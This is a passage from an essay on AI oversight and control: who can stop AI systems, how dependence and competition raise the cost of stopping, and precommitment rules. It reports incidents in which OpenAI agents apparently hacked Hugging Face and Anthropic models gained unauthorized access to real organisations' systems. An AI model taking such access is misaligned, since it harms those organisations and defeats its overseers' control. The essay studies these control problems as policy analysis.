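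It is harder to establish who could have said no, and whether anyone tried. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is mainly about the agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the traffic in May and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened, which matter most for judging the people who could have intervened.

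Rosenbacke and colleagues report the UN panel's conclusion that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. That is surely right, and even saying that people stopped it may overstate their role. Rosenbacke and colleagues also report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this search was oversight rather than control, because it could guide later corrections but came too late to interrupt the incidents it found.

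### Stops that cost too much to use

Even people who notice a problem in time may decide that stopping would cost too much. Suppose that continuing would lead to a loss *L* with probability *q*, and that stopping would prevent the loss but cost *C*. Stopping is then worthwhile only if *qL* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a hospital starts using an AI system to assign beds and schedule operations. In the first month, going back to the old method would cause only a morning of confusion. If the possible loss, *L*, is 100 and the disruption from stopping, *C*, is 2, the staff should stop using the system once they think the chance of the loss exceeds 2%. Five years later, the people who knew the old method have left and other hospitals rely on the system's schedules. If *C* has risen to 40, the staff should wait until the chance exceeds 40%. They can still turn the system off, but they need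 far more evidence before they do, and by the time they have collected it, they may be too late to prevent the loss.

Dependence therefore tends to weaken an unused power to stop a system, even if the mechanism works perfectly. It can also affect outside supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate AI companies while depending on some of them for their own operations. A minister who could order a system shut down may find that her department needs it to pay pensions.

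Competition deters companies from pausing in a different way. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. Suppose two companies are racing and each would lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 4% if both continue, 3% if only one does, and 1% if both pause. A company that pauses alone also loses 5 to its rival. The expected results for one company are as follows.

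| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | −4 | +2 |
| Company pauses | −8 | −1 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and each expects to lose 4. If both paused, each would expect to lose only 1. Each company can stop its own systems, but neither can stop the race without the other.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If pausing alone cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points, a company would have reason to do it whatever its rival did. This may be why companies sometimes stop when the danger comes from their own systems. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It is much harder for a company to halt development in general, because most of the risk would remain. Investment adds to the pressure to continue. Rosenbacke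 and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

One proposal is for companies to begin by publishing who can stop which systems, which any company can do alone. Contracts could later give outsiders the power to stop a system, and laws could make the arrangement binding. Publication is the easiest step because it requires nobody to slow down, but for the same reason it hardly changes the figures in the table. It might shame a company that had no way to stop its systems. A binding agreement would change more, provided that each side could check the other's compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites after 1987.

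Another way to deal with this problem is to decide in advance when to stop. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a fixed amount, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. But people who know about such a rule may change their behaviour in anticipation of it. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had stopped trading on two days. Traders seem to have sold faster as prices neared the limit because they feared being unable to sell later.

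Organisations can also keep their AI systems easy to stop. A hospital could run without its AI system for one day a month, which would maintain the staff's old skills and show how much they had come to depend on the system. But that day would be slower and more expensive than the others, and managers would be tempted to cancel it when the wards were full.
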